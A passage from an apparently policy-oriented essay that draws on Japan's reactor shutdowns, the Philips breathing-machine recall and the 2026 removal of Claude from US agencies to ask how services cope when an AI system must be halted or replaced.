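Japan's reactors shut down by default, without any government ordering a national phase-out. The ministers in office in 2011 wanted much less nuclear power, but they lost the 2012 election, and in 2014 their successors declared nuclear power a key source of electricity while every reactor was still off. Each reactor had stopped on schedule and then needed local consent to restart, and from July 2013 it also had to meet a new regulator's stricter safety rules. Most AI systems have no date on which they stop unless someone approves them again, so a minister who wants one shut down has to order it and take the blame.

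The maintenance schedule also spread the shutdowns over fourteen months, which gave the utilities time to find other power. They would not have had that time if all 54 reactors had stopped at once.

### Gas, oil and less air conditioning

The first response was a chaotic series of rolling blackouts. TEPCO and its northern neighbour, Tohoku Electric, imposed them on ten weekdays between 14 and 28 March 2011, according to Japan for Sustainability. TEPCO spared central Tokyo, with its government offices and company headquarters. Elsewhere it could switch off only whole sections of the network, so essential facilities lost power too.

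By the summer TEPCO had found more generating capacity. It repaired three thermal stations that the earthquake had damaged (9.2 gigawatts, or GW; a large reactor produces about one) and restarted an old one at Yokosuka that had been idle since April 2010 (0.9 GW). It set out to install 1.5 GW of emergency gas turbines and diesel generators, and companies with their own generators sold it another 1.6 GW. The government let thermal stations postpone their inspections for up to a year, although TEPCO (2011) warned that ageing stations might break down if they ran continuously.

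Most of the extra supply came from stations already in service. Before the accident, reactors and coal plants ran day and night, while gas and oil plants ran mainly in the daytime, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Immediate Supply-Demand Stabilization Measures* (2011). The gas and oil plants could therefore run for longer. Haarscher and colleagues think TEPCO had so much spare capacity because it was a regional monopoly with weak grid links to neighbouring regions and had to keep its own reserve.

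The plants also needed fuel, so Qatar, Russia, Australia and Indonesia offered Japan more liquefied natural gas (LNG), and Japanese and Korean companies diverted their own shipments to TEPCO. Gas rose from 29% of the power mix in 2010 to 48% in 2012, while nuclear power fell to 2%, according to *How Fukushima Changed Japan's Power Mix* (Patel, 2014).

Even so, Tokyo did not have enough for summer afternoons, when air conditioning pushes demand to its peak. The government asked everyone in the Tokyo and Tohoku areas to use 15% less than the summer before. For large customers this was a legal order covering weekdays from 9 am to 8 pm, with fines of up to a million yen. Hospitals and nursing homes had lighter targets. Kimura and Nishio, in *Saving Electricity in a Hurry*, report the results for the Tokyo area, adjusted for the weather:

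| Customers | Type of target | Cut in summer 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms | Legal order | 27% |
| Small firms | Request | 19% |
| Households | Request | 11% |
| All | | 19% |

Kimura and Nishio also surveyed firms about how they had cut their electricity demand. Shops and offices made more than 70% of their cuts by using less lighting and air conditioning. Offices raised their average thermostat setting from 26.0 to 27.6 degrees. Large industrial firms made 40% of their cuts by running their own generators and 30% by moving work to nights, weekends and other quiet times. So a good part of what the utilities counted as lower demand was power supplied by customers' own spare equipment.

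Saving electricity inconvenienced some firms and was expensive for others. Large industrial customers spent an average of 15 million yen each, and 61% of them reported harm to their business. Yet the savings lasted into 2012. According to Takahashi, peak demand in TEPCO's area fell from 60.0 GW in 2010 to 49.2 GW in 2011 and was still only 50.8 GW in 2012.

### Coverage without the reactors

The coverage formula can describe electricity supply if power stations take the place of staff. N is then the electricity people need, h × H is the normal output of the non-nuclear stations, and R(t) is any extra supply the utilities can find.

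In 2010 the utilities got 71 of every 100 units of electricity from sources other than reactors, so losing every reactor would have reduced coverage to 71% if those sources had produced the same amount as before. But fossil fuels rose from around 60% of Japan's power in 2010 to 88% in 2012, according to Energy Monitor's *Japan’s Energy Struggles a Decade After Fukushima*. The amount of extra electricity depends on how far total consumption had fallen by 2012. Consumption was 12% lower in fiscal 2015 than in fiscal 2010. Even if all of that fall had come by 2012, fossil plants would have produced about 77 units, 17 more than in 2010. This would have raised coverage to 88% and replaced almost three fifths of the lost nuclear power. If consumption had fallen less, the plants would have replaced more.

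In the first years, spare equipment replaced most of the lost nuclear output over the year as a whole. Peak hours were harder to cover because plants already running at full capacity on a hot afternoon could not produce more. In July 2011 the government forecast that, with no reactors, the nine main utilities would have 163.0 GW in summer 2012 to meet a peak of 179.5 GW, or 91% of what they needed. Another forecast, reproduced by Haarscher and colleagues, has the same supply but a peak of 172.3 GW, which raises coverage to 95%. Electricity savings had to cover the remaining shortfall.

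The expected shortage was worse around Osaka than in the country as a whole. Kansai Electric had relied on reactors for about 45% of its power, and the second forecast gave it 25.3 GW of supply, or 85% of its expected peak demand of 29.6 GW. This probably helps explain why the two reactors that restarted in July 2012 were Kansai Electric's.

Over time, saving electricity became more important than running the spare plants. In fiscal 2015 Japan's reactors produced 279 billion kilowatt-hours less than in fiscal 2010. Zissler, Kåberger and Lovins (2017), in *How Japan has managed to substitute nuclear power and the trade balance*, calculate that lower consumption offset about 133 billion of this, fossil fuels 100 billion and renewable energy 45 billion. They wrote for an institute that promotes renewables, but their figures come from the International Energy Agency. The old gas and oil plants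 had supplied power while slower measures, such as replacing light bulbs and building solar farms, took effect.

### What the shutdown cost

Gas and oil cost far more than nuclear fuel. The economy ministry estimated that every kilowatt-hour moved from reactors to gas and oil plants would add 11.5 yen in fuel costs. Moving 274.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year would add about 3 trillion yen annually, or a fifth of the country's electricity bill.

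By the end of 2013, electricity prices had risen by 16% for households and 25% for industry, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2016). Power stations were emitting over 110 million tonnes more carbon dioxide a year than before the accident, an increase of a quarter. Japan's dependence on imported energy had risen from 80% to 94%. The agency judged that Japan could not sustain this for long.

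The shutdown caused only part of the extra expense. The consultancy Enerdata attributes Japan's record energy bill in 2013 mainly to the weak yen, since the volume of imports had fallen. World prices later fell, which Japan could not have counted on in 2011. Zissler and colleagues point out that in 2016 Japan imported almost 20% more LNG than in 2010 but paid less for it in total.

### Deaths in cold weather

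Higher electricity prices may also have caused more deaths than the accident itself, according to an estimate in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019).

The economists treated the price rise as a natural experiment because reactor closures, not local people's health, had caused it. Regions had relied on reactors to different degrees (3% of the power supply in Chugoku, 44% in Hokkaido), so the closures put more pressure on bills in some places than in others. They found that as electricity prices rose, people used less energy, and deaths increased during very cold weather, when a warm home protects the old and the sick.

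In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) put the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, or 1,362 in total. They conclude that higher electricity prices probably caused more deaths than that within four years, which would average more than 340 a year.

That conclusion extends the estimate from part of Japan to the whole country. Households were also constantly urged to save electricity at the time, and some people may have turned down the heating out of duty, regardless of the price. If the yen and world fuel prices also raised bills, the deaths from that part of the increase were not due to the shutdown. The economists later became more cautious. In the abstract of the 2019 version, they wrote that stopping nuclear production contributed to more deaths than the accident. In the abstract of the journal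 version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), they kept the finding about prices and cold weather but dropped that comparison.

The comparison is also the wrong one for judging the decision, because switching off the other reactors could only prevent future accidents. If the shutdown caused 340 deaths a year, then on deaths alone it was worthwhile only if it prevented an accident as deadly as Fukushima about once every four years, or a much worse one less often. Few people would think the risk stayed that high for long. But counting only deaths leaves out the abandoned towns and contaminated land that another accident could cause, and the illness caused by smoke from the extra fossil fuel.

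The government could also have prevented some of the deaths without restarting any reactors, by subsidising winter heating for poor and elderly households. A government that halts an AI system in a care service would similarly have to choose who bears the cost.

### The case for switching off

Supporters of the shutdown could point out that the utilities had been wrong about basic safety. Zissler and colleagues stress that the industry had assured the public its plants could withstand the earthquakes and tsunamis that might strike Japan. After Fukushima, nobody could be sure which other plants had similar weaknesses, and inspectors needed time to find out.

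After 2011, the regulator and a plant owner found safety problems at several reactors. In July 2024 the regulator concluded that the Tsuruga 2 reactor did not meet safety standards because an active fault ran underneath it. In October 2023 the owner of Tokai 2 stopped work there after discovering gaps near the supports of the new seawall. In 2019 the regulator ordered changes to seven reactors that had already passed its review, because a new analysis suggested that a dormant volcano could erupt more dangerously than people had assumed. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan* describes all three cases, and the association had no reason to exaggerate them because it represents the nuclear industry.

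Zissler and colleagues also argue that the shutdown did far less harm than people had feared. They calculate that energy savings and renewables had replaced 64% of the lost nuclear output within five years.

These findings are a good argument for inspecting every reactor and permanently closing some. They are a weaker argument for leaving all of them off for almost two years, since the regulator later cleared many of the plants. A government with a better idea of which reactors were riskiest might have kept the others running and avoided some of the cost. In 2011 Japan's government did not know which were riskiest, and local people would have had little reason to believe it if it had claimed to know.

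### Why care homes have no idle power stations

A power grid is unusually easy to supply from a reserve. A gas-fired station already has a trained crew, so running it at night as well as by day takes much more fuel but probably few extra workers. The fuel can arrive by ship within weeks, and customers can't tell whether their electricity came from a reactor or a gas turbine.

Care homes have no comparable backup. No country keeps thousands of trained care workers idle in case a machine fails, and it is hard to bring in more from abroad at short notice. The 60-resident home whose sensors were recalled would have to find two more workers. Residents also can't cut their need for help by 15% between 9 a.m. and 8 p.m. the way electricity users can cut consumption. In 2011 the government set lighter electricity-saving targets for hospitals and nursing homes because it recognised that some services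 can cut very little.

In 2011, Japan could not always send electricity where people needed it. Eastern Japan's grid runs at 50 hertz and western Japan's at 60, because nineteenth-century engineers in Tokyo bought German generators and those in the west bought American ones. The western utilities could have covered Tokyo's peak demand, according to an industry executive cited by Haarscher and colleagues, but the converters between the two grids could carry only about 1 GW. Services that use incompatible AI systems might have a similar problem if, for example, a warehouse could not lend its spare robots to another because the second warehouse's software did not recognise them.

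The nuclear case is most relevant to services where other equipment can take over. A parcel depot could keep its old conveyor belts in working order. A town hall could maintain a second supplier's software for paying child allowances, so that it would not need clerks to calculate them by hand. The backup must not have the same fault as the system it replaces, so a robot cannot back up another that runs the same faulty model. Japan's gas turbines met this condition because they did not share the reactors' weaknesses.

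Somebody also has to pay for backup equipment that mostly stands idle. TEPCO could pay for it because it was a monopoly and could recover its costs from customers. A freight company competing on price has less reason to maintain a backup system, and a care home that is already losing money has even less reason to.

### Fifteen reactors in fifteen years

By October 2026, fifteen reactors had restarted, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). Their combined capacity is 14.6 GW, out of 33.1 GW for the 33 reactors that are still usable, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. The other 21 of the original 54 are permanently closed. Nuclear output reached 101 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to Power Technology's *Japan’s nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026), or about 35%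 of its fiscal 2010 level.

The median time from application to restart for the fifteen reactors was nearly five years, according to the World Nuclear Association's table of applications. Sendai 1 took about two years from its application in July 2013. TEPCO applied to restart unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant by capacity, in September 2013 and switched it on in January 2026. In February, the US Energy Information Administration expected unit 7 to restart in 2029 or 2030 (EIA, 2026). In November, TEPCO announced a delay to the plant's second restart after finding a construction problem, as Paraskova (2026) reported in *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*.

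Governments that wanted the reactors back could do little to speed up the restarts. In 2022 the prime minister announced that nine reactors would be running by that winter and seven more by the following summer, but the utilities missed both targets. Safety work cost between US$700 million and US$1 billion per reactor, regardless of size, so owners scrapped several small, old ones rather than upgrade them. The rules also kept changing. Mihama 3 restarted in June 2021 but had to stop four months later because its owner had missed a deadline for building an anti-terrorism facility.

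Meanwhile, Japan adapted to doing without its reactors. Households and firms used less electricity, developers built solar farms, and by 2015 companies had 43 coal-fired power projects planned or under construction. Each of these changes made it easier to go another year without reactors and weakened the case for spending a billion dollars on a restart.

Officials and companies may resist even a well-justified temporary halt to AI if they expect it to last a decade, and Japan's reactors give them grounds for that fear. A quick return has risks too, as Waymo found when its taxis went back to the freeways. Japan's regulator took far longer, but it checked each reactor against new standards before letting it run, and it found a reason to refuse Tsuruga 2.

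## The recall of Philips breathing machines

In June 2021 the Dutch company Philips recalled millions of machines that help people breathe, most of them used at home during sleep. Nobody had a stock of spare machines comparable to the idle gas-fired stations Japan had when its reactors stopped. For a year or more, many patients had to choose between using a machine that might harm them and going without one. The case did not involve AI, but it matters here because users differed widely in how long they could do without the device, from less than an hour to months.

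### The foam and the evidence against it

Most of the machines treat sleep apnoea, in which the airway collapses during sleep. A CPAP machine keeps the airway open by blowing air through a mask at a steady pressure, and a BiPAP machine alternates between two pressures. The recall also covered ventilators, which help people breathe or breathe for them. Ventilators made up 5% of the devices that users later registered with Philips.

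The machines contained polyurethane foam to reduce noise and vibration. The foam could crumble into black particles, which the user might inhale or swallow, and it could give off harmful gases. Heat, humidity and cleaning with ozone could make it break down faster. In its recall notice, Philips (2021) listed risks ranging from headaches to possible cancer, but it knew of no deaths.

Estimates of the number of machines differ. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives 15 million worldwide. *Veterans Health Administration response to 2021 recall of Philips Respironics devices* (Belkora, Fields and colleagues, 2023), a case study of the US veterans' health service, gives about 5 million. The larger figure probably includes machines people had stopped using. Philips received about 1,300 complaints in 2020 and reported a complaint rate of 0.03%, which implies about 4.3 million machines.

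Philips had little evidence of harm when it recalled the machines. Only eleven patients had reported symptoms that needed treatment, such as coughs and sinus infections, and the company assumed the worst case. The FDA still put the recall in its most serious class, for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. By the end of April 2022, the agency had received more than 21,000 reports linked to the foam, including 124 deaths, according to the research firm Hayes. Such reports don't establish that the foam caused the illness, and publicity about the recall gave sick people a reason to suspect their machines.

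In July 2023 Philips concluded from later tests that its sleep machines were not expected to cause appreciable harm. The head of the FDA's device centre replied that the tests were not adequate to judge the risk and that more were needed (Shuren (2023), in *CDRH Provides Update on Philips June 2021 Recall and Maintains Recommendations*). Philips (2026) reports that the extra tests confirmed its earlier findings, and cites 13 independent studies that found no link between such machines and cancer in people with sleep apnoea.

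Researchers have studied other illnesses much less. *There Was Something in the Air* (Valdes Bracamontes and Dubey, 2025) describes a patient whose lung disease cleared up after the patient stopped using a recalled machine, but a single case can't show how common this is. In February 2026, more than four and a half years after the recall, Philips was still testing the ventilators.

### Comparing two risks

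Philips told CPAP and BiPAP users to stop using their machines and ask their doctor about other treatment, though those with no alternative could discuss whether to keep using them. It told people on life-sustaining ventilators not to stop or change their treatment until they had talked to a doctor.

For any user, stopping made sense if the foam was likely to do more harm before a replacement arrived than going without treatment would. Someone whose ventilator does all of their breathing would die without it, and no plausible risk from the foam could outweigh that. A person with mild apnoea might only be tired without treatment, so even a small chance of cancer could justify stopping.

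Most users fell somewhere in between. In *Philips Respironics Recall of Positive Airway Pressure and Noninvasive Ventilation Devices*, four specialists in sleep and lung medicine (Owens, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) set out which patients should not stop using their machines before talking to a clinician. The table combines their advice with the recall notice.

| User | Main danger of going without | Advice while waiting |
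|---|---|---|
| Person on a life-sustaining ventilator | Death | Do not stop without medical advice |
| Person with severe apnoea, or with heart, lung or neurological disease | Serious illness | Do not stop before talking to a clinician |
| Professional driver or pilot | Falling asleep at work and injuring others | Do not stop before talking to a clinician |
| Person with mild apnoea | Sleepiness | A clinician may suggest a break, with close follow-up |

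Hospitals differed slightly on which patients could pause treatment. NewYork-Presbyterian's *Philips Recall Notice* told patients with moderate as well as mild apnoea that they could choose to do so.

Stopping could only prevent future exposure to the foam. Someone who had used a machine for five years and expected to wait another year for a replacement would avoid a sixth of the total exposure by stopping, although that last year might be the most harmful, because problems were more likely in older machines. The length of the wait was unknown, which made both risks hard to estimate.

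Patients also received conflicting advice. Philips' website for patients at first told CPAP and BiPAP users to stop using their machines, and by November 2021 the company had added that they should consult their doctor. FDA's *Recommendations for Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* warned that stopping could be riskier than continuing for some people. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, told users of every type of machine not to stop without speaking to a doctor (*Philips recall action for CPAP, Bi-Level PAP devices and mechanical ventilators*).

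### Rationing the replacements

The US veterans' health service identified 725,145 people who probably had a recalled machine, and it expected a shortage lasting one to two years. Philips planned to replace machines in the order in which people registered. The service's ethicists considered that method and a lottery, but recommended that the service give the machines it controlled to the patients with the greatest clinical need.

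Doctors then sorted patients into tiers based on the state of the machine and the patient's health. The top tier included people with other illnesses whose symptoms had begun while they were using a recalled machine. It also included people whose machines were more than five years old, contained visible particles or had been exposed to ozone. People with moderate to severe apnoea and other illnesses, but no symptoms from the foam, came next. Those with mild apnoea and no other illness came last.

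Medical records didn't show whether a patient had used an ozone cleaner or seen black specks in the tube, so the service asked patients to make appointments. It invited 793 sleep clinicians to its briefings on the recall, or one for every 914 patients. If every patient had taken a half-hour appointment, each clinician would have spent 457 hours on them, more than eleven working weeks. Fewer patients probably came, since only 51% opened the service's emails, even after three attempts. Still, sorting users one by one takes a lot of skilled time, and a country short of care staff would have to find that time just as the machines were being switched off.

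Belkora and colleagues, several of whom worked for the service, did not evaluate whether the tiers left patients better off. They recommend that health systems stockpile devices and write contracts that require manufacturers to keep supplying the patients with the greatest need.

### What patients did

*Philips recall cut CPAP use despite TGA advice* (O'Rourke, 2026) describes a study at Austin Health, a hospital group in Melbourne, that measured how long 368 patients used their machines before and after the Australian notice. Average use fell from 5.56 to 4.23 hours a night, a drop of 24%, even though the regulator had advised people to continue. About three quarters of the patients cut back, but only around 5% stopped completely. The patients were on a subsidised programme and could not afford to buy or hire another machine.

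Patients who cut back tended to have milder apnoea, and those who increased their use tended to have more severe disease. So patients appear to have done some of the triage themselves. The study has no comparison group using another maker's machines, and the pandemic may explain part of the fall in use.

In the United States, more people seem to have stopped treatment. Robbins, Epstein and colleagues surveyed 136 sleep clinicians in the second half of 2022 for *Quantifying the impact of the Philips recall on patients with sleep apnea*. Most of the clinicians had advised patients to keep using the machines. The clinicians reported that about 60% of patients did so and 26.5% stopped treatment. Patients had most often learned of the recall from the news. Philips' instruction to stop may explain some of the difference from Australia, but the US figures are clinicians' estimates, while the Melbourne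 figures come from measured use.

Clinicians noticed harm, but nobody seems to have measured how many accidents, strokes or deaths the interrupted treatment caused. Namen's *Inequity regarding Disbursement of Refurbished/Replacement Positive Airway devices* reports a survey of 427 members of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, of whom 55% had seen patients' health suffer and 85% reported delays in care.

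Research on the treatment itself leaves the number of deaths uncertain. *Positive Airway Pressure, Mortality, and Cardiovascular Risk in Older Adults* (Mazzotti, Waitman and colleagues, 2024) followed 888,835 older Americans with sleep apnoea and found lower mortality among those who had started using a machine, but people who accept treatment may also look after themselves better in other ways. Randomised trials avoid that problem, and they have not shown that CPAP reduces deaths. However, *Relationship Between CPAP Termination and All-Cause Mortality* (Pépin, Bailly and colleagues, 2022) points out that many participants used their machines too little and few died during the trials.

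If Philips' later tests are right, many people who stopped using their machines gave up a useful treatment to avoid a very small risk, though they could not have known that in 2021.

### Years of repairs

On 1 September 2021 Philips said it intended to finish the repairs and replacements in about twelve months. Nine days later the FDA put CPAP and BiPAP machines on its shortage list, where they stayed until July 2023. The pandemic had disrupted supplies of raw materials, and Philips needed its new machines for people with recalled ones. In Australia, Philips stopped filling CPAP and BiPAP orders for new patients, so the shortage also affected people who had never owned a faulty machine.

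Australia was ahead of many other countries in repairing the machines. Repairs there began in November 2021 and had reached about 20% of registered devices by mid-December and over 60% by July 2022. In the United States, a doctor writing in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that many patients were still waiting after a year, and many had paid US$500 or more for another machine. Buying from a different manufacturer worked well enough for simple machines. But doctors generally regarded self-adjusting BiPAP machines as not interchangeable, according to *Switch of Nocturnal Non-Invasive Positive Pressure Ventilation (NPPV) in Obstructive Sleep Apnea*.

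The order in which patients received replacements was also slow to change. The FDA had warned Philips that a first-come, first-served queue might fail those at greatest risk, and in March 2022, nine months into the recall, it told patients how to apply for priority. That month it also ordered Philips to notify users of the recall, because the company's efforts to do so had been inadequate. Owens and colleagues had already asked why Philips did not use the patient information on its own server to warn people directly.

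Some repairs introduced new faults. Certain reworked CPAP and BiPAP machines had wrong or duplicate serial numbers, which could make them run on another prescription or deliver no treatment. The patients least able to go without a machine had kept breathing through the old foam, and some then received repaired ventilators whose new foam could come loose, block the air and suffocate them. That fault led to another recall, covering about 13,811 ventilators, according to 24x7's *Reworked Philips Ventilators Get Class I Recall for Potential Foam Debris Issues*.

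On 9 April 2024 a US federal court entered a consent decree, a settlement that the court can enforce. It requires Philips to give affected patients a new or repaired device or, in some cases, a partial refund, and independent experts must check the company's work. The decree also restricts the production and sale of new machines at Philips plants in Pennsylvania and California until the plants meet the rules. Philips can keep servicing machines already in use. It can also sell devices that count as medically necessary, but must give up the profits on them. The decree is thus close to a pause, with an exception for patients who depend on the products.

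Philips said that by then it had dealt with more than 99% of the "actionable registered" sleep machines. That figure excludes people who never registered and registrations the company could not act on. According to AASM, the sleep medicine academy, some registered patients were stuck because they no longer had an equipment supplier to confirm their prescription. In Namen's survey, 52% of clinicians cited patients who did not understand the process, and a third cited patients who could not manage the electronic communication. Registration for sleep machines in the United States and Canada closed at the end of 2024, according to Philips' *Voluntary Recall Information*.

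The ventilator repairs were still unfinished in February 2026. Darroch (2026) reported in *Philips settles sleep apnoea case with US regulators for €288m* that Philips reached an agreement in principle in November to pay the US justice department €288 million over the sleep machines.

### Recalling software from a care home

A recall of AI software could also be legally complete without removing every faulty system. A supplier might notify every care home on its list and close the cases of those that replied, while the faulty system kept running in a home that had changed owners or had nobody to deal with the notice.

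The residents who depended most on a care home's room sensors would tend to be left with faulty ones the longest. If the manufacturer recalled the sensors, staff could immediately switch them off for people who sleep soundly and rarely fall, but might have to leave them on for residents who get up confused at night until somebody was free to watch them. But care homes have an option that ventilator users lacked, because a person can replace a sensor. A manager with one spare night worker could assign that worker to the most dependent residents, and staff would then switch off those residents' faulty sensors first.

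A supplier can change software faster than foam. Philips had to repair or replace the machines one at a time. An AI supplier with a sound earlier version could roll back the software in thousands of connected homes overnight, without new parts and without residents having to register.

The same connection would let a supplier or government switch off every user at once. Philips' patients still had the machine beside the bed, so they could ignore the instruction to stop, and most American patients apparently did so with their doctors' support. If Philips could have disabled all the ventilators remotely and had done so in June 2021, people would have died that night. A bad update could just as quickly give every user the wrong settings, whereas a bad repair affects only the patient using that machine. Suppliers can reduce both dangers by changing the system for small groups of users at a time,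 starting with those who can most easily manage without it.

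## The order to remove Claude from US government agencies

In February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic. Civilian agencies began cutting off access the same day. The Pentagon, which had Claude in classified systems, took about seven months to stop using it, and used it in the war with Iran during that time. The Pentagon could switch to rival models, and nobody had found a dangerous defect in Claude. The case is therefore good evidence of how quickly a large organisation can replace one AI system with another, but it offers little evidence about whether such an organisation could manage without AI.

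### The dispute behind the order

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov, whose terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

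In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that the lawmakers who wrote surveillance law did not foresee what AI makes possible. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful military decisions.

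On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and agencies in a similar position six months. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, or until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems.

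Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. He later said Anthropic executives had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to their limits. He also complained that one executive had questioned how the military used Claude in an operation.

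Anthropic answered that it could not enforce its limits technically or reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. He had also offered several times to help move the military to another supplier.

### Opposite rulings from two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California restored the situation that existed before the order. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, but argued that it could not trust Anthropic as a supplier.

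The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon "had ample support" for seeing a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

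The rulings had little effect on the removal of Claude from military systems. In the March order, Lin (2026) said that the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could switch to other suppliers by lawful means.

### Civilian agencies stopped within days

On Friday 27 February, the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, suspended it on a shared AI platform. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended its version early the following week, and the Treasury no longer had access to Claude by the end of that week. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons also paused work it was funding by any team that used Anthropic's AI.

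The health department announced that it would disable Claude and, on 2 March, told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The department had not prepared to lose Claude, since it still had to find out what depended on it. Even so, the court's account mentions no service that broke down, probably because these agencies used Claude as an assistant and still had the employees who had done the work before. In the coverage formula, H had not fallen and h was still high.

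The absence of reported trouble is weak evidence that there was none, since no agency seems to have published figures on delays or extra hours. Anyone who fell behind also had little reason to say so while the president was denouncing the company.

### Seven months to replace Claude in military systems

Claude was harder to remove from the Maven Smart System, software that the American company Palantir makes to help the military find and rank targets. McNamee's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites Washington Post reporting that Maven was using Claude to draw on large amounts of classified data during the first days of the Iran war. Sources told the newspaper that the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was ready.

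In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven (Rouzouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

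Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that Maven had moved "months ago". Together with Stanley's estimate, that puts Maven's move between seven weeks and five months after the order. The department as a whole missed its 180-day deadline, but probably by no more than a month.

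On 11 October Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without affecting operations. It was now using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models whose weights anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

Scientific American explains why such a change is slow. Engineers have to remove the model from each piece of software separately, and its replacement must pass security reviews before it can run on a classified system. One interviewee said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months. Operators who spent months learning where the old model tended to go wrong also have to get used to the new model's mistakes.

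The Pentagon declined to discuss the details of the transition with Scientific American, and no official appears to have given a cost. There are no published figures for how many systems used Claude or how often its replacements make errors. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok faster, but he had argued for the removal. Sankar's company sells Maven and advertises the ability to switch between models. Their accounts may be right, but no independent evaluator has published a comparison of the models.

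### Using a "risk" for six more months

Anthropic pointed out in court that keeping Claude in a war for months contradicted the Pentagon's stated concern that the company might sabotage a military operation. But a phase-out can make sense for the risk the government described. The installed copies of Claude could not change by themselves, and the military had tested them before use. If officials mainly worried about what the company might put into a future version, they could refuse new versions at once and take longer to remove the old one.

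A newly discovered safety defect would be different, because it would already be in the installed copies. Officials would have to choose, as Philips' patients did, between using a suspect machine and having none until a substitute was ready. The Pentagon avoided that choice because it had a six-month allowance. The rival models were the reserve, R(t), in the coverage formula, and the military kept Claude running until that reserve was large enough, so coverage did not have to drop.

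Sankar's figures are a rough guide to how much work would have gone undone without that allowance. He said that planning a day of 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. At 40 hours a week, the work fell from 4,000 hours to four. If the military had kept only five of the 50 planners and then lost the software, the same plan would take them 20 weeks. However, Sankar is selling the software, and his comparison covers all of Maven, of which the language model is only one part. Commanders could also reduce the planning needed by ordering fewer strikes.

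The Pentagon seems to depend on AI much less on its unclassified systems. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official said the government systems were slower because GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal, lacked AI agents and email access. The portal offered Google's Gemini and had added Grok and ChatGPT at the end of August. Staff who get so little help from a system would not lose much if it disappeared.

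### A flaw in every leading model

Michael said that, whatever anyone thought of Anthropic, it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model". Having several suppliers protects a user against a dispute with one of them or a fault in one company's product. It would not help if the fault came from something all the leading models share, such as how developers train them.

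At the appeals hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks apply equally to the models that replaced Claude, so if unpredictability alone justified removing an AI system, the Pentagon would have had no acceptable replacement.

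The difference would matter a great deal to the half-staffed Japanese town hall, where 50 people and an AI system do the work of 100. Suppose the town hall had to switch off a faulty model immediately and needed seven months to install another supplier's. In that time it would finish about half its work and build up a backlog of three and a half months. The backlog would be painful, but it would stop growing once the new model was running. If every available model had the same flaw, the backlog would keep growing until somebody fixed the flaw or the town found more staff.

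Seven months is only a rough guide to how long a town hall would need to replace its AI model. It would face fewer security reviews than the Pentagon, but it would also have less money and fewer engineers. A care home might need longer to replace the model in a robot, because the new model would also have to control the robot's arms safely.

### Who holds the switch

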